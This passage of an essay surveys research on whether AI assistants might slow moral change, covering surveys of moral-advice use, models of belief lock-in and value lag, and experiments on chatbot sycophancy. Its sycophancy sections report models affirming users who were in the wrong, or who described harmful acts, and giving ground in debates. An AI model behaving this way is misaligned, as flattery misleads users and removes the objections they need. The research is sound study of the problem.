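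*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that developers shouldn't align AI to aggregated preferences at all, because even coherent and locally accepted preferences often drive societies toward dysfunction. People don't always act on the values they profess, so a more legitimate version of this approach might be to hold users to those values. The developer then wouldn't have to impose her own morality. Kenward and Sinclair would probably reply that people also ignore or disparage the values they profess when living by them requires sacrifice.

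Developers who do want an AI to follow its users' preferences still have to choose which point in time those preferences come from. *Moral Change or Noise?* examines whether an AI should follow a person's earlier moral preference or the later one when the two differ. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) shifts the concern from AI aligned to a shared consensus to personal assistants, each aligned to its user's past preferences. Its simulations also point to value lock-in.

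### How many people ask AI for moral advice?

When Kenward and Sinclair wrote, few machines gave moral advice. Now the potential audience is huge. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of American adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily. How many want moral advice depends a lot on what counts as moral:

- Some 27% of Americans take personal, emotional or social queries to chatbots, according to a poll by Elon University and The Washington Post that Newsday reported. Among people who use AI for social and emotional purposes, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), which is based at Elon, found that 53% turn to it for advice on difficult situations with other people. If these are the same group, that's about one adult in seven.

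- About 6% of a large sample of Claude conversations in March and April 2026 asked for personal guidance, Anthropic reports. Four topics (health, careers, relationships and money) made up 76% of those. Ethics was one of five topics sharing the rest, so it can't have been the main subject of more than about 1.4% of all conversations. But many questions about relationships are moral ones, and the count left out requests for opinions in general terms, such as whether eating meat is wrong.

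- In an August 2026 poll of 1,011 American adults, reported in NPR's *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons* (2026), 11% of AI users had sought spiritual guidance from it. Nearly seven in ten said they never would.

- Acceptance can rise quickly. IBTimes UK's *Should You Confess Sins to AI?* (2026) describes surveys of 1,797 American Latter-day Saints, in which the share who accept AI advice on personal ethical dilemmas went from about 25% in 2025 to 42% in 2026. Students at a church university did some of the 2025 research, so the two years may not be fully comparable, and accepting advice in principle isn't the same as asking for it.

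Asking for advice is also different from handing over the decision. *Taking Turing by Surprise?*, a 2018 paper on machines in morally loaded settings, warned that people who take a "moral holiday" might find that their moral muscles have atrophied. Few people seem to hand over their moral decisions yet. In 1.5 million Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found severe signs of users handing over moral judgements in fewer than one in a thousand. That could still be a lot of conversations, since hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. Milder cases also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers couldn't determine why.

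In the experiment by Park and colleagues, participants chose no adviser 12% of the time when the task was a consultation, and 38% of the time when the AI would act for them. People also seem to judge the advice they get. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarizes a study in which people reported following AI advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations, but also one in which few adopted moral advice that was badly justified. So the third step is a plausible forecast, but at present most people seem to treat AI as one adviser among several.

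### Do reformers lose their audience?

The fourth step has the least evidence behind it. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 695 Americans in 2025 and found that those who often sought moral advice from chatbots also tended to seek it from many human sources. They seem to be adding chatbots to their human advisers rather than replacing them, although a survey taken at one time can't show whether the same people will consult their friends less in five years.

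There are some signs that people might turn to AI for advice instead of friends or family. In a British poll by the Social Market Foundation, more than half of the adults who had asked AI for personal or relationship advice found it more helpful than friends or family, according to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*. These adults had already chosen to ask AI, so they probably liked it more than others would. In the Claude conversations, 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned having looked for support elsewhere, but Anthropic notes that transcripts can't show whom people would have asked instead.

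Even if AI does replace friends and family as sources of advice, it may not replace reformers. Few people seek advice from activists; they encounter them unasked, through a petition, a boycott or a colleague who won't eat meat. An assistant that only answers questions doesn't prevent those encounters. It's more likely to matter afterwards, when someone who has had an uncomfortable conversation with a colleague asks the assistant whether the colleague had a point.

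## What do mathematical models of the feedback loop predict?

Kenward and Sinclair made their argument in words, so it doesn't establish how much people would have to trust a machine, or how outdated the machine would have to be, before moral change slowed noticeably. Other researchers have since modeled the loop between people and assistants with equations. These models show which assumptions produce a freeze and which produce only a delay, but they can't show that a freeze is under way.

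### Counting the same evidence twice

Qiu and colleagues imagine a group trying to estimate an unknown number, μ. It might be the age of a rock or, if there are moral facts, how wrong it is on a 0-to-10 scale to keep hens in cages. The group's N members are one AI assistant and N − 1 users. In each round, every member takes a measurement equal to μ plus a random error with variance σ². For the hens, a member could take a measurement by visiting a farm.

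Each member holds two beliefs. The private belief is the average of the member's own measurements. Its precision, p, measures how much confidence those measurements justify. After t rounds, p equals t/σ², so it grows by the same amount each round. The aggregate belief, with precision q, combines the private belief with what the member has heard. Members report only their aggregate beliefs.

Users hear from the assistant but not from each other, and the assistant hears from all of them. Two weights describe how seriously they take what they hear:

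- λ₁ is the weight the assistant gives to each user's belief. It stands for the strength of preference tuning.
- λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the assistant's belief.

A weight of 1 takes the other side's confidence at face value. With a weight of 0.1, a belief reported with a precision of 50 counts as if it had a precision of 5. Confidence then changes from round to round like this:

- user's q(t + 1) = p(t + 1) + λ₂ × assistant's q(t)
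- assistant's q(t + 1) = p(t + 1) + (N − 1) × λ₁ × user's q(t)

Each new estimate is an average of the private estimate and the estimates the member has heard, weighted by the same quantities.

Users and the assistant both mistakenly treat what they hear from each other as independent evidence. A user tells the assistant that she is fairly sure caging hens is fine. The assistant's next answer partly reflects her own opinion, but she takes it as a second opinion and becomes surer. She then reports her greater confidence, and the assistant learns from that too. Substituting one rule into the other shows that any given amount of confidence comes back two rounds later, multiplied by (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

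If that product is below 1, the echo dies away and everyone's belief settles on μ. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially, while real evidence grows by only a fixed amount per round. The users' own measurements soon have little effect on their beliefs, and the whole group settles on a wrong value with increasing confidence.

Qiu and colleagues prove this for any pattern of who listens to whom. They arrange all the weights in a grid, or matrix, and lock-in follows if its spectral radius is greater than 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which confidence grows per round in the long run, and for one assistant and its users it is the square root of (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂. (They print the theorem with the symbol for private beliefs, which always converge on μ, but their proof is about the aggregate ones.)

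When N = 101 and both weights are 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, exactly on the threshold. Lock-in requires a product above 1, so beliefs still converge on the truth, although in simulations the members become overconfident along the way. If both weights rise to 0.11, the product is 1.21 and confidence grows by 10% a round. After 100 rounds, the initial confidence has grown about 13,800-fold, while a user's own evidence is only 100 times what it was after round one. Measurements from the first seven rounds get about half the weight in the group's final belief. If both weights are 0.09, the product is 0.81 and there is no lock-in.

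Qiu and colleagues also ran the equations 15 times with the product at each of three values. At 0.9 the group reached the true value, at 1.0 it moved toward it but with too much confidence, and at 1.1 it settled on a false value every time.

### How much the threshold tells us

Having hundreds of millions of users rather than a hundred may not push ChatGPT past the threshold of 1, because the weights probably shrink as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues point out that a poll of 5 million people may influence a reader less than a private talk with five friends. If the assistant divides a total weight of 1 among all its users, the product equals λ₂ however many users there are. Lock-in would then happen only if people trusted the assistant's confidence more than their own.

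So a lot depends on whether training adds up users' confidence or averages it. Fitting a reward model looks more like averaging, because an answer that 80% of raters prefer gets the same lead in reward whether there are 100 raters or 100,000. The next training step can exaggerate that lead, though, so real systems may fall between the two.

The theorem also doesn't determine how wrong the final belief will be. In the example with weights of 0.11, the group's final error would typically be only about 3% of the error in a single measurement, because even the early rounds pool a hundred people's measurements. This assumes that their errors are independent, but moral errors often aren't. Bristol merchants in 1750 had similar interests and heard similar excuses, so pooling their views would have preserved their shared errors.

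For moral change, the more important result is that new evidence has little effect after lock-in. Suppose that in round 100, after lock-in, every user learns something important about how hens experience pain. This would have shifted their beliefs earlier, but by then they are so confident that it hardly matters. This is a freeze in the sense that people respond less to new reasons, and it happens even if the locked-in belief is nearly right.

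The result still holds if users differ in how much they trust the assistant and their trust changes slowly, as long as the combined strength of the loop stays above 1 by some margin. It depends heavily on users not noticing the loop, because a user who knew that the assistant had learned from her could discount its agreement. Qiu and colleagues also name forces that work against lock-in, such as fact-checking and capabilities that models acquire without learning from humans. How these forces interact with the loop is still an open question.

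### A hundred simulated Redditors

Moral views aren't numbers, so Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to run 100 agents and gave them opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The four topics were whether public discourse has become stupider since Donald Trump's first election, whether population decline is good for future generations, whether a Supreme Court ruling on political spending was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring.

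The same language model also played the role of an authority. In each of 200 rounds, it read the agents' opinions and gave its own, and the agents then updated theirs. Another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with the most extreme positions on the topic at either end.

The agents converged on every topic, always near one end of the scale, at around 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, they started in two camps, averaging about 0.5, and converged at about 0.9. Qiu and colleagues report the same pattern across eight runs. Some agents switched sides completely. An agent that had argued that a shrinking workforce "tanks innovation" might end up holding that a well-managed decline benefits future generations.

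The instructions probably explain part of this. The authority had to pick one of the agents' existing opinions, so it could never contribute a new one. The agents were told that the authority had expertise and how much to trust it. They also had to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words and couldn't say that the issue was complex, which made it hard to stay in the middle. A single language model simulated the authority and all the agents, so its leanings may have influenced their final opinions.

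The agents never received any evidence either. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a gap, because people are locked in only if they keep their view when they have good reason to change it. The simulation shows that a group can reach agreement through an assistant that only repeats its members' opinions, which is a weaker result. (Their analysis of real chat logs is separate evidence, about whether users' ideas are becoming more alike.)

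### An assistant that remembers its user's past

In July 2026 Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind published a model of personal assistants, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. Here every user has her own assistant, which learns from her alone. The model keeps track of three things for each user:

- V is the user's current values.
- M is the assistant's record of her values.
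- E is the set of values that would serve her best in her present surroundings.

Each of these is a list of 60 numbers, but a single number is enough to follow the argument. At every step the assistant updates its record:

M(t + 1) = M(t) + λ × (V(t) − M(t))

This λ isn't a trust weight like λ₁ and λ₂. It is the assistant's learning rate, meaning the share of the gap between its record and the user's real values that it closes in one step. The user's values change too:

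V(t + 1) = V(t) + α × (M(t) − V(t)) + w_learn × (E(t) − V(t)) + w_soc × (neighbours' average − V(t)) + w_explore × random noise

Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though they admit this is an unusual use of the term. It measures how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its record of her. The record is always somewhat out of date, so the assistant pulls her towards her own past. The other terms are her learning from experience (w_learn), the influence of the people around her (w_soc), and small random changes (w_explore). By default, α and λ are 0.1, w_learn and w_soc are 0.05, and w_explore is 0.001.

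If everyone's surroundings favour the same values, the random noise averages out, and the influence of neighbours does too, because one person's move towards a neighbour is matched by the neighbour's move towards them. The average user's values then change only in response to the assistant and her own experience.

Now suppose the surroundings drift at a constant speed, v. Eventually the user and the assistant move at speed v as well, each some distance behind. Two steps give the size of the lag:

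1. The record moves by λ × (V − M) per step. This has to equal v, so the record stays v/λ behind the user.
2. The user moves by w_learn × (E − V) − α × v/λ per step. This also has to equal v, so E − V = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w_learn).

With the default settings, the lag is 0.2/0.005, or 40 times the drift speed, so the user is 40 steps behind her surroundings. Without any influence from AI (α = 0), she is 1/0.05, or 20, steps behind. The model doesn't fix how long a step is, but if it were a month, she would hold the values that suited conditions 40 months ago rather than 20.

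The lag depends a great deal on how quickly the assistant learns, as these figures from the same formula show:

| Learning rate λ | Steps the assistant's record is behind the user | Steps the user is behind her surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 24 |
| 0.1 (default) | 10 | 40 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 220 |
| No assistant | – | 20 |

Even the fastest assistant doesn't bring the lag below 20. Tomašev and colleagues prove that, under constant drift, the combined error of the user and her assistant always rises with α, so the best fixed level of influence is as close to zero as possible. This is because the assistant in their model learns about E only from the user and can only pull her backwards. An assistant that told her something new about the world might shorten the lag, but their model doesn't include one.

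### A delay or a freeze?

After the user starts using the assistant, her values change more slowly for a while, as their lag behind her surroundings grows from 20 steps to 40. They then change exactly as fast as her surroundings again, and pass through the same positions as they would have without the assistant, but 20 steps later.

A sudden change in the surroundings, such as a technological breakthrough or an ecological crisis, has a bigger effect. Tomašev and colleagues call this a normative shock. In their equations, a user without an assistant closes 90% of the gap to her new best values in about 45 steps, while a user with the default assistant takes nearly 100. The assistant doesn't slow her at first, because its record still matches her values, but it pulls her back once her values start to change. In their simulations, recovery took longer when the assistant's influence was stronger,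 and it became much slower when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1.

They also compared α = 0.1 with α = 0.5 after an extreme shock. They report that the group with weaker assistants recovered quickly, and they describe the other group as trapped in outdated values. But the simulation ended 120 steps after the shock. With the other settings at their defaults, the equations imply that a user in the second group would close 90% of the gap after about 290 steps. Their stability proof also shows that the effects of any single shock eventually die away. So people still respond to new conditions, but much more slowly, which is closer to a freeze than the steady lag is.

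Some extensions of the model slow change permanently. In one, the surroundings depend partly on what people think, because institutions follow public opinion. E then moves at the speed of outside forces, v_exo, plus κ_E × (average V − E), where κ_E measures how responsive institutions are. In the steady state everything moves at:

v_exo / (1 + (κ_E / w_learn) × (1 + α/λ))

If κ_E is 0.05, society without assistants changes at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce, because public opinion holds institutions back. With the default assistants it changes at a third of that speed, and if λ falls to 0.01 it changes at a twelfth. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation" because the assistants hold users back, and users hold back the institutions that would otherwise have moved ahead of them. Unlike the steady lag, this is a lasting fall in the rate of change, and it could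 be large enough to count as a freeze, though nobody has measured κ_E or α in a real society.

Another extension lets the assistant filter what the user sees of the world. The lag rises from 40 steps to 90 when half of her picture of her surroundings comes from the assistant's record (φ = 0.5), and to 490 when 90% does (φ = 0.9). A user who saw the world only through the assistant would stop adapting to the world. This may be the most worrying result if people come to get most of their news and explanations from a chatbot. But it assumes that the assistant shows them only their own past values reflected in the world, while real chatbots also draw on a huge body of other people's writing.

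Tomašev and colleagues represent a company's written principles as a fixed set of values, C, which pulls on the assistant's record with strength w_const. They find that C draws everyone towards the same point. For example, suppose two groups have best values of +1 and −1. With w_const at 0.1 and the other settings at their defaults, a neutral C keeps the groups at +0.5 and −0.5, even if they never talk to each other.

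If the surroundings keep changing while C, the company's principles, stays fixed, the same equations also imply a permanent slowdown. With those settings, users' values would change at half the speed of their surroundings, so the gap would keep growing. A company could prevent this by revising its principles as quickly as the surroundings changed. In this model, fixed company principles are therefore more likely to freeze values than an assistant that follows its user, because the user's values keep changing.

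### Why users might not notice

In the model, a user can keep relying on an assistant that keeps her behind the times. The probability that she relies on it is P = e^(−γ × d²), where d is the distance between V and M, and γ, which is 5 by default, measures how much mismatch puts her off. The distance d compares the assistant with the user, not with the world. At the default drift of 0.002 per step, the record is 0.02 away from her values and P is 99.8%, even though her values are 0.08 away from what would serve her best, twice as far as without an assistant. Tomašev and colleagues call this the trust trap, in which the user and the assistant agree with each other, so nothing seems wrong.

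Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with its user whatever the merits, makes the trap harder to escape. The model represents it with a number s between 0 and 1, so that the chance the user relies on the assistant is P = e^(−γ × (1 − s) × d²). With a slow assistant (λ = 0.01) and no sycophancy, the record is 0.2 away from the user's values (d = 0.2) and she relies on it 82% of the time. With s at 0.9, she relies on it 98% of the time. In this formula, sycophancy hides how outdated the assistant's picture of her is without changing her mind.

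The trust trap plays a smaller role in these equations than in the discussion around them. P determines how many tasks the user gives the assistant, and therefore how well she does, but it has no effect on α, so a user who had stopped using her assistant completely would still feel its full pull. If the pull weakened as she used the assistant less, as it presumably would in reality, noticing a mismatch would help to free her, and sycophancy would do more damage by keeping her from noticing.

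### An assistant that backs off

Tomašev and colleagues' remedy is to let the assistant's influence vary. When the user's values are far from what her surroundings require, α should fall, and when she has caught up it should return to normal:

rate of change of α = −η × α × (V − E)² + κ × (α_target − α)

Here η sets how fast the influence drops, α_target is its normal level, and κ (unrelated to κ_E) sets how fast it returns. In a simulated shock, a fixed α of 0.8 kept the user close to her old values, while the adaptive version let her move away from them. Lowering α alone wasn't enough, because the assistant's record stayed near her old values and pulled her back once its influence returned. So they also raised the learning rate during the shock, setting λ to its baseline plus η_λ × (V − E)², where η_λ sets the size of the increase. The assistant then followed her to her new values.

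The main difficulty is that both formulas need E, the values that would serve the user best, and a real assistant has no direct access to them. Tomašev and colleagues say that developers would have to use substitute signals. Someone would have to choose those signals, which raises the same problem of legitimacy as choosing progressive values for a machine. Very fast updating could also make the assistant swing back and forth. A simpler version might weaken the assistant's influence whenever the user seems to be reconsidering something. This would not require a view of which values she should end up with, but nobody has tested it in this model.

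### Both models assume a right answer

Qiu and colleagues assume a true value, μ, and Tomašev and colleagues assume a best set of values, E. Without these targets, the models couldn't measure how far people fall short, but each target causes problems when the models are applied to morality.

E stands for the values that work best under current conditions, and those values may be morally terrible. In Bristol in 1750, a merchant who shared his neighbours' view of the slave trade did better than one who didn't. In the model, the Quakers who condemned the trade would count as maladapted, and an assistant that pulled people towards their past values would be a drawback even if those values were better than the new ones. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't distinguish good change from bad, and they suggest that a strong anchor to the past could protect people against the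 erosion of human rights, for example.

Moral reform also tends to work the other way around, with campaigners whose values don't suit their surroundings trying to change those surroundings. The version of the model with responsive institutions comes closest to this, but in it public opinion only holds institutions back, and nobody's values are ahead of E.

μ stands for the true answer, and moral questions may not have one. If they don't, it makes no sense to call lock-in of moral beliefs "false." But people would still mistake echoes of their own opinions for support and become too confident to respond to anything new.

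Neither model includes births and deaths, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that their model is reasonable only within a generation. This omission is a serious limitation because much of the change in moral attitudes appears to come from younger generations replacing older ones. A young person has no past values for an assistant to hold her to, so the anchor might matter less for her. But if she grows up with an assistant trained on older people's preferences, she might never develop the different views she would otherwise have had.

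### AI that edits messages

AI can also influence opinions by editing what people write to each other. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve posts on 13 contested topics while keeping the writer's meaning. The models tended to shift the posts in a consistent direction, for example towards gun control and against atheism. In the mathematical model, each person's opinion is a mix of their original view and their neighbours' edited posts. Each edit moves a post slightly towards a fixed position, so the AI has the same effect as an extra neighbour whom everyone hears and whose opinion never changes. Suppose people give 30% of the weight to their original view, and each edit moves a post 10% of the way to the fixed position. In a simple network where everyone has equal influence, the average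 opinion then shifts about 1.9 times as far as it would from a single round of editing. In simulations on real social networks, the shift was up to 8.9 times as large. The editing also dampens later change. With the same numbers, if everyone's original view moved by 10 points, the average opinion would move by only about 8.

### AI that can't cheat

An assistant with firm moral rules might make people behave better but leave fewer good people. Ao and Wu (2026) study this in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two people each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. In their example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Some people in the model are selfish. Others, called conditional cooperators, value mutual cooperation for its own sake, but cooperate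 only if they expect at least half of the people they meet to do the same.

Now suppose everyone chooses between a moral AI agent, which can only cooperate, and an unrestricted one, which can cooperate or cheat, and the other player can see the choice. If 40% of people are conditional cooperators, nobody cooperates without AI. With it, 70% of the conditional cooperators adopt the moral AI and some cooperation begins, but selfish people keep the unrestricted AI and cheat them. Ao and Wu assume that the type of person who earns more becomes more common over time, so the share of conditional cooperators falls from 40% towards about 17%, where nobody chooses the moral AI any more. Without the moral AI, the share would have stayed at 40%.

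This effect is a moral decline rather than a freeze, and it happens because selfish people do better than conditional cooperators, not because anyone is persuaded. It also depends on people having to deal with whoever they meet. If they can refuse to deal with anyone whose AI is free to cheat, one possible outcome is that selfish people adopt the moral AI too, because nobody will trade with them otherwise, and the conditional cooperators stop losing ground.

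## Do agreeable assistants remove the friction that moral change feeds on?

None of these models includes a friend who objects. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, sycophancy only keeps a user from noticing that her assistant's picture of her is out of date. Some psychologists have a simpler worry: an assistant that takes people's side spares them the uncomfortable conversations that would have made them reconsider.

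Suppose a man buys eggs from caged hens. At a family dinner his niece tells him this is cruel, and he snaps at her. He goes home uneasy. A few years ago he would have phoned his sister, who would have told him the girl had a point. Now he tells an AI assistant about it, and it replies that his frustration is understandable and that everyone makes their own choices about food. He feels better, doesn't phone his sister, and buys the same eggs next week.

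For conversations like this to slow moral change, four things have to be true:

1. Assistants usually take the user's side.
2. Their agreement leaves people surer of themselves than they would otherwise have been.
3. The assistant takes the place of someone who would have objected, and doesn't just add one more voice.
4. People lose a chance to rethink a moral attitude (here, about hens) as well as a chance to apologize.

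Researchers have good evidence that assistants take the user's side. Whether this makes people more certain they are right depends on what the agreeable assistant is compared with. There is much less evidence about whether assistants replace people who would object, and almost none about their effect on attitudes to public moral questions.

### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several open-weight models. They gave the models three sets of prompts and measured how often the replies affirmed what the user had done or planned to do, excluding replies that took no clear position.

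| Prompts | Number | Humans affirm | Models affirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts whose authors the forum judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful, deceptive or illegal acts | 6,560 | – | 47% |

The paper's headline finding is that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans do. This figure seems to be an average of gaps in percentage points, because the forum's rate is zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The 87% in the table comes from also reading the gap for everyday advice, 48, as percentage points.

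The Reddit posts come from r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes one poster who had left rubbish in a park with no bins. The models rarely told such users they were "right". Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* gives the example of someone who had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. Participants in the team's later experiments rated agreeable and critical AIs as equally objective, so people may not notice this kind of flattery.

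The Reddit result has a weakness because Cheng and her co-workers chose posts that the forum had condemned, so a model that sometimes disagreed with Reddit would look sycophantic. Much of the same team addressed this in *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026). They took 1,591 disputes in which the forum had cleared the author, had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other party's point of view, and asked 11 models for a verdict on both versions. The models cleared both parties in 48% of the pairs. In one dispute, a poster had refused to help their mother after she said "you know nothing". GPT-4o cleared the poster, and it also cleared the mother when she was the one asking.

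The paper calls this moral sycophancy, meaning a model affirms whichever side the user presents. Leniency could produce the same score, since a model that cleared 69% of posts at random would clear both parties about 48% of the time. Two people who had each heard only one side might also clear both. But the reason doesn't matter much for the man with the eggs, because he hears no objection whether his assistant is lenient or sycophantic.

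*ELEPHANT* also measures less obvious kinds of agreement. When people asked for everyday advice, the models accepted the user's framing of the problem 88% of the time, compared with 60% for human advisers. This may matter more for moral attitudes than open praise does, because people seldom ask whether an ordinary practice is wrong. A baker who asks where to buy the cheapest eggs hasn't raised a moral question, and an assistant that accepts his framing won't raise one either. But most human advisers wouldn't raise one, so less moral challenge is lost than a reader might infer from the 88% figure.

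These models are now fairly old. In the newest broad comparison, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the economists Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning, and they measured how far the reply favoured arguments for that side. They found no clear trend toward more sycophancy over time. Anthropic's own results for Claude Opus 4.7 in relationship disputes suggest that at least one company has reduced it. Neither measurement covers models released after spring 2026.

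Assistants may also be slightly less sycophantic about moral questions than about personal ones. In an experiment in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots about a quarter of a standard deviation less sycophantic in moral conversations than in personal ones. The difference between chatbots designed to be sycophantic and those designed not to be was about nine times as large.

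Researchers know much less about real conversations. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, or one in 1,300. About 40% of the Claude conversations they studied, from a week in December 2025, concerned software and similar technical work, where the risk was minimal. Their estimate is of little use for judging everyday agreement, because reassuring a man about his eggs wouldn't count as severe. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), another Anthropic study, sorted the values expressed in real conversations into a hierarchy. Transcripts like these can show when an assistant sides with its user, but they usually end before anyone can tell whether the user's attitude changed.

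### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how this agreement affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. They read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or said it was wrong, then wrote to the other person. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds. The table gives the difference between the affirming and the critical AI on a seven-point scale.

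| Experiment | What varied besides agreement | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a (804 people, imagined dispute) | Warm or machine-like style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| 2b (801 people, imagined dispute) | Whether the reply supposedly came from a person or an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| 3 (800 people, real dispute) | Nothing | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The third experiment is the closest to real life, and its effects are the smallest but still substantial. People who had talked to the affirming AI were about 25% more convinced that they had been right, and about 10% less willing to apologize, take the first step or change their behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those the AI had criticized apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had agreed with.

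Neither the style of the reply nor its label made a significant difference to these judgements. People trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. The replies had more influence on people who saw the adviser as objective. The affirming replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may explain their effect, since a man who hears only about his own frustration has less reason to think about his niece, and even less to think about the hens.

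Participants rated the affirming AI's answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. This gives companies a reason not to reduce sycophancy (a later section covers how much of it comes from engagement and how much from preference tuning).

In the same issue, Science published a commentary on the study, *In defense of social friction* (2026), by Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Perry told Scientific American that advice from real people can bring friction, which doesn't feel good but is something "we learn from". She worries that people who get distorted feedback gradually lose track of how to get along with others. *Against Frictionless AI* argues more broadly that AI also removes useful effort from work and from life in general.

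Perry's point is about social skills, so it only partly supports the worry about moral change. Someone who never hears objections will be worse at handling them, which could make him less responsive to a reformer. But he could also get worse at dealing with his family while his moral attitudes changed as fast as everyone else's. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, went further and told Stanford that sycophancy makes people "more morally dogmatic". The experiments measured how sure people were about one dispute, not whether they became more rigid about moral questions in general.

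### Compared with what?

All these effects come from comparing an AI that agreed with one that disapproved. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because they found that people often took neutral replies as mild approval. So we can't tell from the experiments whether agreement made people surer, criticism made them less sure, or both. The comparison is a good one if the man would otherwise have phoned his blunt sister, but if he would have gone to bed and forgotten about it, we learn little about what he lost by using the assistant.

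A letter in *Science* made a similar argument about the human side of the comparison. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (July 2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted that training on user preferences would predictably produce sycophancy but questioned the method of comparison. His main objection, quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), is that highly rated online comments may not capture how people deal with each other face to face, where they are also likely to flatter.

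In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and her co-authors defended using the judgements of strangers with no stake in the dispute. They said that many people expect an AI to be a neutral outsider, and that they got similar results with paid online raters. They agreed that friends and relatives might answer differently, and said that nobody knows whether this would make the gap with AI larger or smaller. Meng's objection seems to me more important for moral change. People confide mostly in those who are fond of them, and if those confidants would have taken their side anyway, an agreeable assistant removes very little friction.

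Two other teams have made the comparisons that Cheng's experiments lacked. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one, using a second AI pass to remove approving language from the neutral replies. In one of its experiments, 1,099 people discussed conflicts with one or the other. Those who used the sycophantic AI didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral one. This suggests that a fair part of the difference Cheng found came from the critical AI, which would mean that AI can supply friction when developers allow it.

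In a study by Conlon and Schwardmann, about 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30. Some were moral, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger who would receive double the amount, with a 10% chance that the money would get lost. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted with an AI for advice for up to four minutes on some decisions and made the others alone.

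The AI was sycophantic by the researchers' measure, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. But on average, the conversations still moved people away from that leaning, narrowing the gap between the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. The effect was about as large for moral decisions as for other decisions. The researchers had surveyed 249 experts, and 82% of them predicted that the AI would widen the gap.

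The likely reason is that 38% of the considerations went the other way. Someone deciding alone about the $3 might not think of any argument against his first impulse, so even a biased adviser gives him more objections than he would have had. An AI instructed to be more sycophantic narrowed the gap less, but it still didn't push people further apart than no conversation did. Participants found this version less useful and less enjoyable. If people like about as much agreement as today's assistants already give, this fits with Cheng's finding that they prefer agreement to criticism.

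The experiment doesn't show that sycophancy is harmless. Participants had formed their leanings a minute earlier, about a game they had never seen before, so they had no reputation or habit to protect, unlike someone who has bought cheap eggs for twenty years. Moral change also doesn't always require people to move away from their first leaning. The conversations moved both groups toward the middle, and similar ones might move a person with an unusual moral view back toward the common one.

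### Can an assistant be the one who objects?

Assistants might replace some of the friction they remove if they can raise objections. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a chatbot starts out with an opinion. The study assigned each of 266 people one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some participants read a fixed statement, some debated a standard chatbot, and some debated a chatbot that had personal information about them.

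The participants' positions ended up roughly where they had started. The chatbots' positions moved much more, toward the participants', which left less disagreement by the end. Both sides moved further when the chatbot had personal information, and shifts on either side were most likely after a participant told a personal story.

The chatbots can't be blamed for the participants' unchanged views, since people seldom change their minds on controversial topics in one sitting. The chatbots' readiness to give way is more worrying. Dissenters seem to win people over by being consistent, so a chatbot that gives ground as soon as its user talks about his own life is a poor substitute for a relative who keeps disagreeing. Long conversations may make this worse. Dana Calacci, who studies the social impact of AI at Pennsylvania State University, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to increase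 the longer people interact with a model.

### Does the assistant replace the sister?

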